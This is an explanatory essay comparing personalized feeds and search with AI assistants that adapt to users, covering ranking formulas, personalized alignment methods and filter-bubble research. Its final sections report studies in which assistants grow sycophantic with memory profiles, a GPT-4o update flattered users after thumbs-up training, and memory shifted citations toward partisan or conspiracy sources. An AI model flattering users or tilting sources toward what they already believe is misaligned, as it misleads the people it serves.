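# What personalized feeds and search teach about AI assistants that adapt their values to each user

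## How do feeds and assistants adapt to one person?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, products or search results, for a user. For about twenty years, companies have used these systems to personalize feeds and search engines, so two people who open the same app or enter the same search can see different things. The systems work mostly by predicting what each person will click, watch or answer. Critics have long argued that they put people in filter bubbles, where personalization, rather than the user's own choice of sources, narrows the information they see. Critics also argue that the systems change what people want and that platforms use them to make value choices without announcing them.

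An assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that uses a language model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Assistants now adapt to their users too. Some researchers propose going further, to personalized alignment, which means fitting an assistant's behavior and value judgments to each user instead of to one standard for all. This appeals partly because people disagree about values. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that a single central standard risks imposing the values of a model's creators on every user. An assistant that took its values from each user would seem to avoid this problem. Feeds offer the longest record of what happens when software adapts to individuals, but how much of that record applies to assistants depends on how feeds and assistants each work.

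### Inside a feed

X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). Its description of the May 2026 version is detailed enough for a reader to follow a single request from start to finish (X, 2026).

When a user opens the feed, the system loads that person's engagement history, which is recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time and return visits. It then gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. The rest come from a similarity search over everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a list of the same length, and the system picks the posts whose lists best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by authors the user has blocked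 or muted.

Next, a network adapted from the language model Grok-1 takes the user's history and a candidate post and predicts the probability of each of fifteen actions. Eleven of these are actions a platform would normally welcome, like replying, sharing, following the author or lingering on the post. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, so the network learns what makes a post relevant to a given person from past engagement, not from rules written by engineers.

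The system then turns the separate predictions into one number:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \times P(\text{engagement } k \mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the item, and $k$ runs over the kinds of engagement. $P(\text{engagement } k \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user will engage with the item in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives to that kind of engagement. On X, likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Ordering items by a score like this is called engagement-based ranking. Experiments usually compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

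Changing the weights can reorder a feed even if the user, the posts and the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so its score is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. Post B has a 20% chance of a like, 0.5% of a reply and 0.02% of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.23 and ranks first. If the platform doubles the weight on replies, post A rises to 0.40 and post B only to 0.28, so post A ranks first instead. The weights, unlike the probabilities, don't depend on $u$, so they are where a platform's own priorities enter the formula most directly.

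X's description says which weights are positive and which are negative, but not how large they are. Twitter released an earlier formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that this formula gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback. The institute also noted that platforms tend to change their weights often. Twitter had already updated the published file once.

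Before showing anything to the user, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from outside the user's network, selects the top-scoring posts, and removes spam and violent material. X designed the model to score each post independently of the other candidates so that scores stay consistent and reusable. As a result, ten near-identical posts can all score well, and the adjustment for repeated authors has to be a separate step.

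Each of the user's likes or mutes then joins the history that the system loads for the next request. Less often, engineers retrain the network on the accumulated record. This record is incomplete because it includes only reactions to posts that an earlier ranking showed people.

### Revealed and stated preferences

A feed of this kind relies mainly on revealed preference, which is what others infer a person wants from what the person did. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a Google announcement, gives an example of how accurate data can lead to a wrong inference. An assistant sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and concludes that the user loves golf, when in fact they love their son, who plays. The user can correct the assistant by saying "I don't like golf".

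Stated preferences are clearer than behavior but scarcer. Guan and colleagues observe that people are often reluctant to say what they want, can't put it into words, or don't know. Feeds let users state some preferences, for example by muting a keyword, but they collect far more clicks and pauses, which are ambiguous.

### How an assistant adapts

A language model writes an answer one small fragment at a time, computing probabilities for each fragment from the text before it, which is called the context. A developer can make one model answer two people differently by putting different text in the context or by changing the computation through training.

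The simplest form of adaptation relies on instructions the user writes. ChatGPT has a setting for custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes as telling the assistant what it should know about the user and how the user prefers it to respond. These instructions are almost purely stated preferences.

Memory consists of stored notes or past conversations that an assistant draws on when it later answers the same user. It works much like custom instructions, in that the model itself can stay the same for everyone while the personal information is given to it as text. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?* explains that the system may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones.

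The source of the text has changed over time. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2024 version of ChatGPT's memory saved notes during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process that synthesizes notes from past chats, including details the user never asked it to keep. The 2026 version builds on that process and also revises old notes, so that "going to Singapore" becomes "went to Singapore" once July is over. ChatGPT can now also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Google's Gemini can draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search if the user turns the feature on.

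Personalization has improved but is still not very reliable. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites the company's own tests, in which recall of facts about the user rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. In the 2026 tests, ChatGPT still failed to follow recorded preferences more than a quarter of the time.

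Developers can adapt an assistant more deeply by training it. They usually show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will rate an answer. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. An ordinary reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one score, $r(x,y)$. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds the user $u$ as a third input, $r(x,y,u)$, so the same answer to the same question can score high for one person and low for another.

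One way to build such a score, described by Guan and colleagues, is to rate each answer on fixed dimensions, such as technical depth or brevity, and store each user's stance on every dimension as a number between −1 and 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's stance on that dimension and adds the results to estimate how that user would judge the answer. Feeds use the same formula, but they personalize the predictions and apply the same weights to everyone. Here the stances act as personal weights on ratings that are the same for every user, though someone still has to choose the dimensions.

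Developers don't simply maximize the reward. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, give the standard training objective, which has a second term. With the user written in, it reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y,u)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the assistant's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The first term is the average reward for answers given to user $u$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the same assistant before this stage of training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes that movement.

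The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r(x,y,u)/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the user's reward for one is higher by 1. The trained assistant will give that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other if $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often if $\beta = 0.1$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps every user's assistant close to the shared model, while a small one makes the user's estimated taste the main influence on the answer. A small $\beta$ is risky when the estimate is poor, because training then amplifies the reward model's mistakes along with the user's real preferences. Since the policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities, this kind of personalization can't add answers that the shared model couldn't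 already give.

### Learning a person from a few choices

Poor estimates are normal because one person's interactions with an assistant are usually too few to learn much from, as Xie and colleagues note. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) adds that it isn't practical to gather enough data, or to store a separate copy of the model, for each user. So current methods use data from many people to learn how to interpret a few signals from a new user.

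Singh and colleagues' few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) is a clear example. Its training data record who made each choice. Each training round picks a user, places a few of that user's past choices in the model's context (such as preferring a recipe book to a video for learning to cook), and tests the model on another choice by the same user that it hasn't seen. For both the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss takes the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference model's. It pushes the gap between the two logarithms toward $1/(2\beta)$, so a smaller $\beta$ again means a bigger departure from the reference model. After many rounds over many users, the model can adapt to a new user from a few examples of their choices, without further training.

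Eight either-or answers can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. To learn more about the user from these answers, the researchers add an optional step in which the model first writes a description of the user and then refers to it when responding.

Singh and colleagues had no suitable large public record of real people's choices, so they used language models in place of users to generate over a million synthetic choices. In tests on 1,500 synthetic users, the method's answers beat the unpersonalized model's 82.6% of the time, and 90.3% of the time when the method used a written description of the user. A model given the user's true description won 90.9% of the time.

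The more interesting test used 50 real people. Each person made choices on nine questions, then compared personalized and unpersonalized answers to eleven new ones. They preferred the personalized answer 68% of the time against the base model and 72% against a version trained on the same range of viewpoints without adapting to anyone. The researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so those differences don't explain the preference. The effect looks real but moderate, since chance is 50% and people preferred the generic answer in roughly three comparisons out of ten. The researchers call the study preliminary. It used a small model (3 billion parameters) and questions the researchers chose. It also took place in one sitting, so it measures whether people like a tailored answer when they see it but doesn't show how a year of such answers would affect them.

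### Style, facts and values

"Adapting to the user" can mean different things, which should be treated separately. Adapting style changes how an assistant explains something. Guan and colleagues imagine two people asking about gene editing. One gets clinical data and off-target effects, while the other hears about a smart eraser for mistakes in DNA. The two accounts differ in wording and detail but can still agree.

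When an assistant adapts to known facts about its users, its advice differs because their circumstances differ. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography, and ChatGPT names a trigger that fits the camera and housing it has on record for that user. A photographer with different equipment would get a different recommendation, and neither would think the other had received bad advice.

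Value judgments are different. Guan and colleagues also imagine two people who ask what happens after death. The assistant tells one that brain activity ceases and assures the other, citing the Gospel of John, that a place awaits them. The survey presents both answers as legitimate tailoring within the bounds of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the answers disagree about what happens after death, and no fact about the two users settles which is right.

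In practice, the line between adapting to a person's preferences and adapting to their values is blurry. OpenAI gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that memory should respect. That stored note can reasonably keep meat out of meal plans, but it could also tilt an answer about whether eating animals is wrong. The line is also blurry for FSPO. FSPO's developers deliberately kept to questions about podcasts and weekend plans and left values out, because of the risk of echo chambers. Yet they also tested the method on PRISM, a collection of human ratings of AI answers that includes contested political questions. There it predicted which answer a person preferred 82.8% of the time, against 61.7% for a method that pools everyone. Nobody checked the answers such a model would write, but the result suggests that any limit on adapting values has to come from outside the method. OpenAI's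 *Model Spec* (2025) sets one such limit by barring personalization from overriding any principle above the level of "guideline", the company's term for defaults that context can change.

### What differs between a feed and an assistant

A feed selects from what other people have posted, while an assistant writes its own content. This limits the worst a feed can show someone, and a researcher can, at least in principle, list the candidate posts and see which ones were not shown, but there is no such list for an assistant. Zollo and colleagues point out that the space of possible responses is far too large to explore with one user, which is why assistants have to use other users' histories. The size of that space also means that an assistant can write a sentence that fits one reader and that nobody else will ever see.

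A feed relies mostly on users' behavior, while an assistant can also use what they tell it. Users explain what they are trying to do, correct the assistant, and write down how they want it to respond. This should be an advantage, given the golf problem, but the gap is narrowing. Background memory infers preferences from conversations about other things, and Gemini's access to YouTube and Search history gives it much the same record that recommender systems use.

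The last difference is in training. A feed's network also learns from everyone, but it takes the user's history as an input, so its predictions are specific to that user. Most assistants still learn from pooled feedback, through a reward model that doesn't take the user $u$ as an input. Guan and colleagues call this the de facto standard and describe its target as an average over all users' preferences. An average works badly when people want opposite things. Among Singh and colleagues' synthetic users, some want glowing film reviews and others want harsh ones, and one shared reward can't satisfy both. So a typical assistant today adapts to a user mostly through text in its context, while the underlying model reflects everyone's ratings and the developer's rules.

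One user's approval can therefore change how an assistant responds to other users. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation of a failed update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter people and agree with them when accuracy or good advice called for something else, including people who had never rated an answer.

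## Did personalized feeds and search put people in filter bubbles?

Eli Pariser, an American activist and writer, coined the term "filter bubble" in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) retell his best-known example in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. During the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests, while others got links to travel agencies. Pariser feared a loop in which a system shows a person more of what they click on, then treats the next click as evidence that the person wants it.

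His thesis combines three claims that researchers can test separately: that personalization narrows what people see, that it does so more than their own choices would, and that the narrowing changes their attitudes. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a feed can be one-sided because the user follows only one side, and a user can read a one-sided feed without changing their opinions.

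### How much search results differ between people

Two people's screenshots can't show that a search engine is personalizing, because identical searches often return different results even without personalization. Search companies constantly update their indexes, store slightly different copies of them in different data centers, and test changes on some users. Earlier searches can also affect later results. When Hannák and colleagues searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google listed the chain's Hawaii stores as well as the local one.

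Their audit, which first appeared in 2013, subtracts this noise. They had 200 people with Google accounts run the same searches at the same time as control accounts. The controls' results differed somewhat from each other, so the researchers counted only the additional difference between real people and controls as personalization. It came to 11.7% of results on Google, and 15.8% on Bing in a test with 100 people. Results near the top of the page varied less than those further down.

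Searches about politics were among the most personalized, but this is weak evidence for Pariser's bubble. When the researchers read the most personalized Google results, most of the differences came from location, such as links to different branches of a store. They then built accounts that differed in one respect at a time (age, gender, browser, past searches, sites visited) and ran 120 searches from each every day for a month. Only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address made a measurable difference. Searches from different states typically differed by about one result per page.

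Google could have used people's browsing to rank their search results, since it or its subsidiaries had tracking cookies on 63% of 1,500 leading websites. However, the audit's invented browsing histories imitated demographic groups, such as people earning over $150,000, and none imitated Democrats or Republicans. Hannák and colleagues also warn that any such finding can go out of date because search engines change often.

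Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) tested the political version of the filter bubble claim in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (published in *Nature* in 2023). During the 2018 and 2020 election seasons, several hundred Americans installed a browser extension that saved the Google results shown to them and recorded which pages they went on to visit. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. They compared the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

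| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they visited from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites they visited overall | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the 2020 gap in search results is close to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, and the 2018 gap in overall visits is comparable to the distance between *Salon* and the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Search terms and demographic differences such as age accounted for most of the small gap in search results. People's own choices therefore separated the parties more than Google's ranking did, at least on desktop computers and at the level of whole news sites. The method can't detect whether two people got different articles from the same newspaper.

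David Lazer, who worked on both studies, said in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'* (Stening, 2023) that Google could plausibly favor the news sites each person already visits and that people might be happier if it did. In his team's data, Google did not favor those sites. Search may even show people too much of the same thing, the opposite of Pariser's worry that they would have too little in common. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 US elections, cites audits in which a few outlets supplied much of the news in Google's results, which could be bad for journalism.

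### Separating the recommender from the user's taste

People who search say what they are looking for, while a feed or video sidebar leaves more of the selection to the software. Feeds and sidebars are therefore a harder test of the idea that people choose their own bubbles. A person who watches many far-right videos may have wanted them or may have clicked whatever the sidebar offered, and viewing records can't show which. Bots that blindly click recommendations can't either, because they show only where the recommendations lead and not what a real person would have watched otherwise.

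Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with the real viewing histories of 125 Americans, about three quarters of them heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same evidence about all four. Then the accounts split up. One, the control, went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always took the top sidebar recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers compared the average partisanship $y$ of what the accounts watched after the split:

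$$\text{gap} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{recommendations}}$$

A positive gap means the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by following YouTube's recommendations. The gap was positive for all three kinds of recommendation, with an estimated baseline of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for random homepage videos, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos is 0.08. The gap was small for viewers of mainstream news and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. It didn't change as the bots watched more videos, so there was no sign of a "rabbit hole" in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. A further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

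This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls people further toward the extremes than they would go themselves. But its recommendations do partly follow a person's politics, and they adjust fairly quickly when the person's viewing changes. In a second experiment, some bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a mainstream viewer's, while others kept watching the far-right viewer's videos. The bots that didn't switch kept getting sidebar recommendations almost as partisan as before. For those that switched, far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

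I would put more weight on another limitation, which concerns what the control measures.

The real people had used YouTube for years, and YouTube had recommended some of the videos in their histories. What the researchers call preference therefore includes any taste that earlier recommendations helped form. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the changes cut watch time for "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Nobody outside the company can rerun the older version, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the years since.

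Facebook offers a more direct comparison, because a chronological feed contains only posts from friends and accounts the user chose. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than users who kept the normal ranking. So Facebook's ranking narrowed what people saw beyond their own choice of friends and pages. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* and conclude that personalization accounts for some, but not most, of the like-minded content on Facebook. The chronological feeds also contained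 more material from untrustworthy sources.

Even where recommendations don't push people to extremes, they strongly affect what people watch. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, a month-long experiment with 2,142 frequent users. For two weeks, some users had a browser extension that played videos from reliable, politically balanced news channels in the background, so that YouTube registered an interest in news. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it. Their news also became less one-sided, especially among conservatives. A banner reminding other users of the benefits of news had no observable effect. Yu and colleagues are more worried about people who hardly ever come across the news, such as a sports fan who gets only sports, than about political narrowing.

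Some audits report a political tilt instead. One is titled *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Another, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, reports a Republican skew in the feeds of automated accounts. A tilt that shifts everyone's feed in the same direction isn't a filter bubble, though it may matter a great deal in an election.

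### Do one-sided recommendations change attitudes?

Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later they watched an opening video on the issue and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For half of them, two recommendations agreed with the video they had just seen and two disagreed. For the others, three agreed and one disagreed. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and they spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Then they answered the questions again.

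The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

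The experiments could have missed a real effect. They were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably, and they did detect an effect of the opening video on moderates, but the two sets of recommendations differed by only one video in four. If watching only conservative videos instead of only liberal ones would move someone by 0.10, and the effect is proportional, a 12-point change in the mix would move them by 0.012, too little for these experiments to detect reliably. The recommendations also depended on the last video and not on the person's viewing history, so the experiments tested slanted recommendations more than personalization.

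The fourth experiment partly addresses the concern about dose. Its 1,032 participants watched assigned videos about the minimum wage, in a sequence that either grew steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect on their views, but whether moderates got liberal or conservative videos had a modest effect on theirs.

Experiments on real platforms lasted longer and had similar results. The extra news in Yu and colleagues' study had no effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, hostility toward the other party or support for democratic norms. The chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram reduced the time people spent on the platforms but didn't significantly change polarization or political knowledge over three months. In a companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*,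 Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) criticizes the chronological-feed study. After the election, while the experiment was still running, Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group used the changed ranking, so it saw less misinformation than it normally would have. This mainly undermines the inference that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources. It weakens the result on attitudes less, because users were still randomly assigned to the two feeds and the feeds still differed a lot. But that result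 applies to the ranking Meta used in those months, and a comparison with its ordinary ranking might have given a different result.

### Why short experiments can miss slow or early effects

An effect too small to detect in a month could still matter if it accumulates. A shift of 0.001 a week on Liu and colleagues' scale would be undetectable after four weeks but would reach 0.05 after a year if it didn't fade. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of months or years of exposure. Hosseinmardi and colleagues summarize the best long-run evidence, which comes from studies that followed people's browsing over many months. On average, people didn't watch more radical videos over time, and what they watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere. That counts against a slow drift, but these studies only observed people, so they can't show what the same people would have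 watched without recommendations.

A 2020 experiment on Facebook could have missed early effects, because many participants had already used the site for a decade. If its ranking had changed their views in the first year or two, both groups would have begun the experiment with those changes, and three months of a different feed might not undo them. An experiment on X gives some reason to take this seriously, since turning the algorithmic feed on shifted some political opinions but turning it off didn't shift them back.

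Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' data, histories dominated by far-right videos made up 1.12% of the total. If slanted recommendations moved people with such histories by 0.20, a very large change, and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by about 0.002, a tenth of the smallest effect Liu and colleagues could reliably detect. They report that they were already close to the limit of how many people they could recruit for such a time-consuming study.

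Finally, these experiments change the feeds of some users while the rest of the platform stays the same. If ranking by engagement rewards angrier posts, people will learn to write them, and both groups in the experiment will see those posts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point, noting that they held the supply of videos largely fixed.

None of this makes the popular story of mass radicalization likely. If recommendations quickly changed the views of ordinary users, experiments of this size should have detected it. Slow effects, early effects and effects on small groups are still possible, and it is hard to see how a short experiment could rule them out.

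### What happens as personalization improves?

Most of this evidence concerns systems that have since changed, so it matters whether better personalization makes narrowing worse. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), all Netflix employees at the time, studied this in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, using an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, Netflix kept one group on a frozen version of its recommender system while another group got every improvement as Netflix released it.

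The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each title's share:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_j s_j^2$$

The index is 1 if everyone watches a single title and 0.1 if viewing is split evenly among ten. With the improved system, it fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. The researchers' explanation is that a recommender system defaults to hits when it can't predict what someone would like. A better system does this less often, but it still has too little data on obscure titles.

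This result describes the whole audience and doesn't show that any one person's viewing became more varied. If two people used to watch the same hit, and one now watches only westerns and the other only romances, viewing has become less concentrated, but neither person watches a wider variety and they now have less in common. Subscribers played 1.2% more distinct titles while total plays rose 0.62%, which suggests slightly more variety for individuals, but ten crime dramas also count as ten distinct titles. The study also compared newer personalization with older personalization and had no group without any.

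Language models could have a larger effect because they can use a video's content instead of relying on who clicked it. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. They gave three models summaries of ten videos that a real person had watched in a row and of the 30 videos YouTube had recommended next, then asked the models to reorder the 30 to suit that person. The main analysis covers right-leaning viewing sessions because the data contained few left-leaning ones.

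In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the person's political leaning had an even (50%) chance of ranking above one that didn't. When language models did the ranking, the chance rose to between 59% and 71%, depending on the model, and the top ten videos covered a narrower range of views. Conspiratorial or extreme videos also moved up the list with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8, but not with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers couldn't determine why GPT-5.6 Sol differed.

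Nobody had asked the models to consider politics. Their rankings probably reflected it anyway because people on the left and right use different language, so a model that matches the language of someone's history will tend to match their politics too. In an artificial test where every video was about immigration, the models ranked strongly right-wing videos above the others 80 to 89% of the time for people with strongly right-wing histories. A simpler method that compares texts numerically, without using a language model to rank them, also favored the person's own side in the YouTube data, at 69%. The problem seems to come from matching content closely to a person's history, whichever technique is used. When the researchers added an instruction to diversify the list and demote extreme material, the models ranked extreme videos lower than YouTube did, and the lists still matched people's interests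 at least as well as YouTube's.

No one in the study watched the reordered lists, so it can't show how they would affect clicks or attitudes. GPT-4o-mini also did the political labeling, and more than a third of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial or extreme were ones human reviewers had not put in that category. Still, the rise in like-minded videos appeared with all three models and with the simpler method, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it.

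Pariser's claim that personalization can narrow what people see is the only one of his three that has held up. How much it narrows depends on what designers tell a system to match. His claim that it narrows more than people's own choices do is partly true for Facebook, but the evidence is against it for Google's search results and for YouTube since 2019. Experiments lasting from minutes to three months have found that one-sided content changes attitudes little or not at all, and the effects of years of it are still unknown.

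## Do assistants that know a user tell them what they already think?

A feed narrows what people see by ranking some posts above others. Its users can still scroll down, open another app or notice that every post comes from one side. An assistant usually gives a single answer, so any narrowing happens within that answer. The assistant could agree with something the user has said. It could frame a topic the way the user's side does without endorsing anything, for example by calling a tax cut relief or a giveaway. Or it could leave out objections and alternatives, which is the hardest of the three to notice.

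In a test case from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), the assistant's memory includes a note that a parent prefers high-protein food. The parent says their child has started to like vegetables and asks for fresh, healthy dishes. GPT-4.1 suggests chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, an omelet, a beef salad, and edamame with shrimp. Each suggestion is reasonable, so it is easy to miss that they all add protein and that the list leaves out simpler vegetable dishes. The researchers label this a filter bubble error.

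Users also may not know which notes shaped an answer. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT, more than the user, determines what goes into its memory. The paper warns that constantly adapting to a user's stated beliefs could confine that person to a "conversational filter bubble".

### Memory and the choice of sources

An assistant that searches the web chooses among sources, though the user sees only the ones it cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested whether memory affects that choice. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials. The search tool returned the same results for every user, and only a short memory about the user changed. Hagar repeated each condition many times to separate the effect of memory from random variation, much as the Google audit did with its control accounts.

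When the memory recorded that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. This could be good service, since the user had stated a preference. The other results are more worrying. Memories that identified the user as a Republican, or as someone who distrusts mainstream media, shifted citations to the right. The distrust memory also increased citations of sources that presented misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, although the effect varied a lot between models.

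Google's results hardly differed between Republicans and Democrats, so on this point assistants with memory may come closer than search did to what Pariser feared. However, Hagar wrote the memories and ran the models in open-source software, not in a commercial product. The experiment therefore shows how models use such memories but not how often a real assistant would have them.

### Does personal information make assistants agree more?

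Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. The students asked it their everyday questions for two weeks, averaging 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person behaved badly in all ten. Another model classified a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

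Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile (a summary of the student that a model had extracted from that history).

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
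| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Oddly, the memory profile, a summary of the conversations, had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and the conversations didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Two other results support this. Agreement didn't depend on how accurately a model had inferred a student's personality. And in three of the models, even random conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 5 to 15 points. So the models may have become more lenient in general, without inferring what each student hoped to hear.

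The results for politics were different. The students read short explanations of possible US government policies, some written with their conversation history and some without, and rated how closely each one reflected their own views. On average, the history made no difference. But students who said the model had described their political views very accurately rated the explanations a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model had inferred nothing. A model can't frame a topic in a user's terms unless it can infer the user's politics, and everyday questions often don't reveal them.

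In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built their own simple version of the memory features in commercial assistants, which they couldn't test directly. Their measure is also imperfect because agreeing with someone is often correct. They tried to count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and labeled in advance whether the claim in each message was false, contested or impossible to check.

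When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by anywhere from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A long conversation about math, science and coding slightly reduced agreement, which conflicts with Jain and colleagues' result for random conversations. The two teams used different models and filler text, and neither explains the disagreement.

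The effect also weakened as more text separated the profile from the message. With about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of technical conversation in between, agreement was only 2.42 points above the level without personalization. The user's apparent openness to disagreement made a bigger difference than the profile did. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message showed little openness and 14.0% when it showed a lot.

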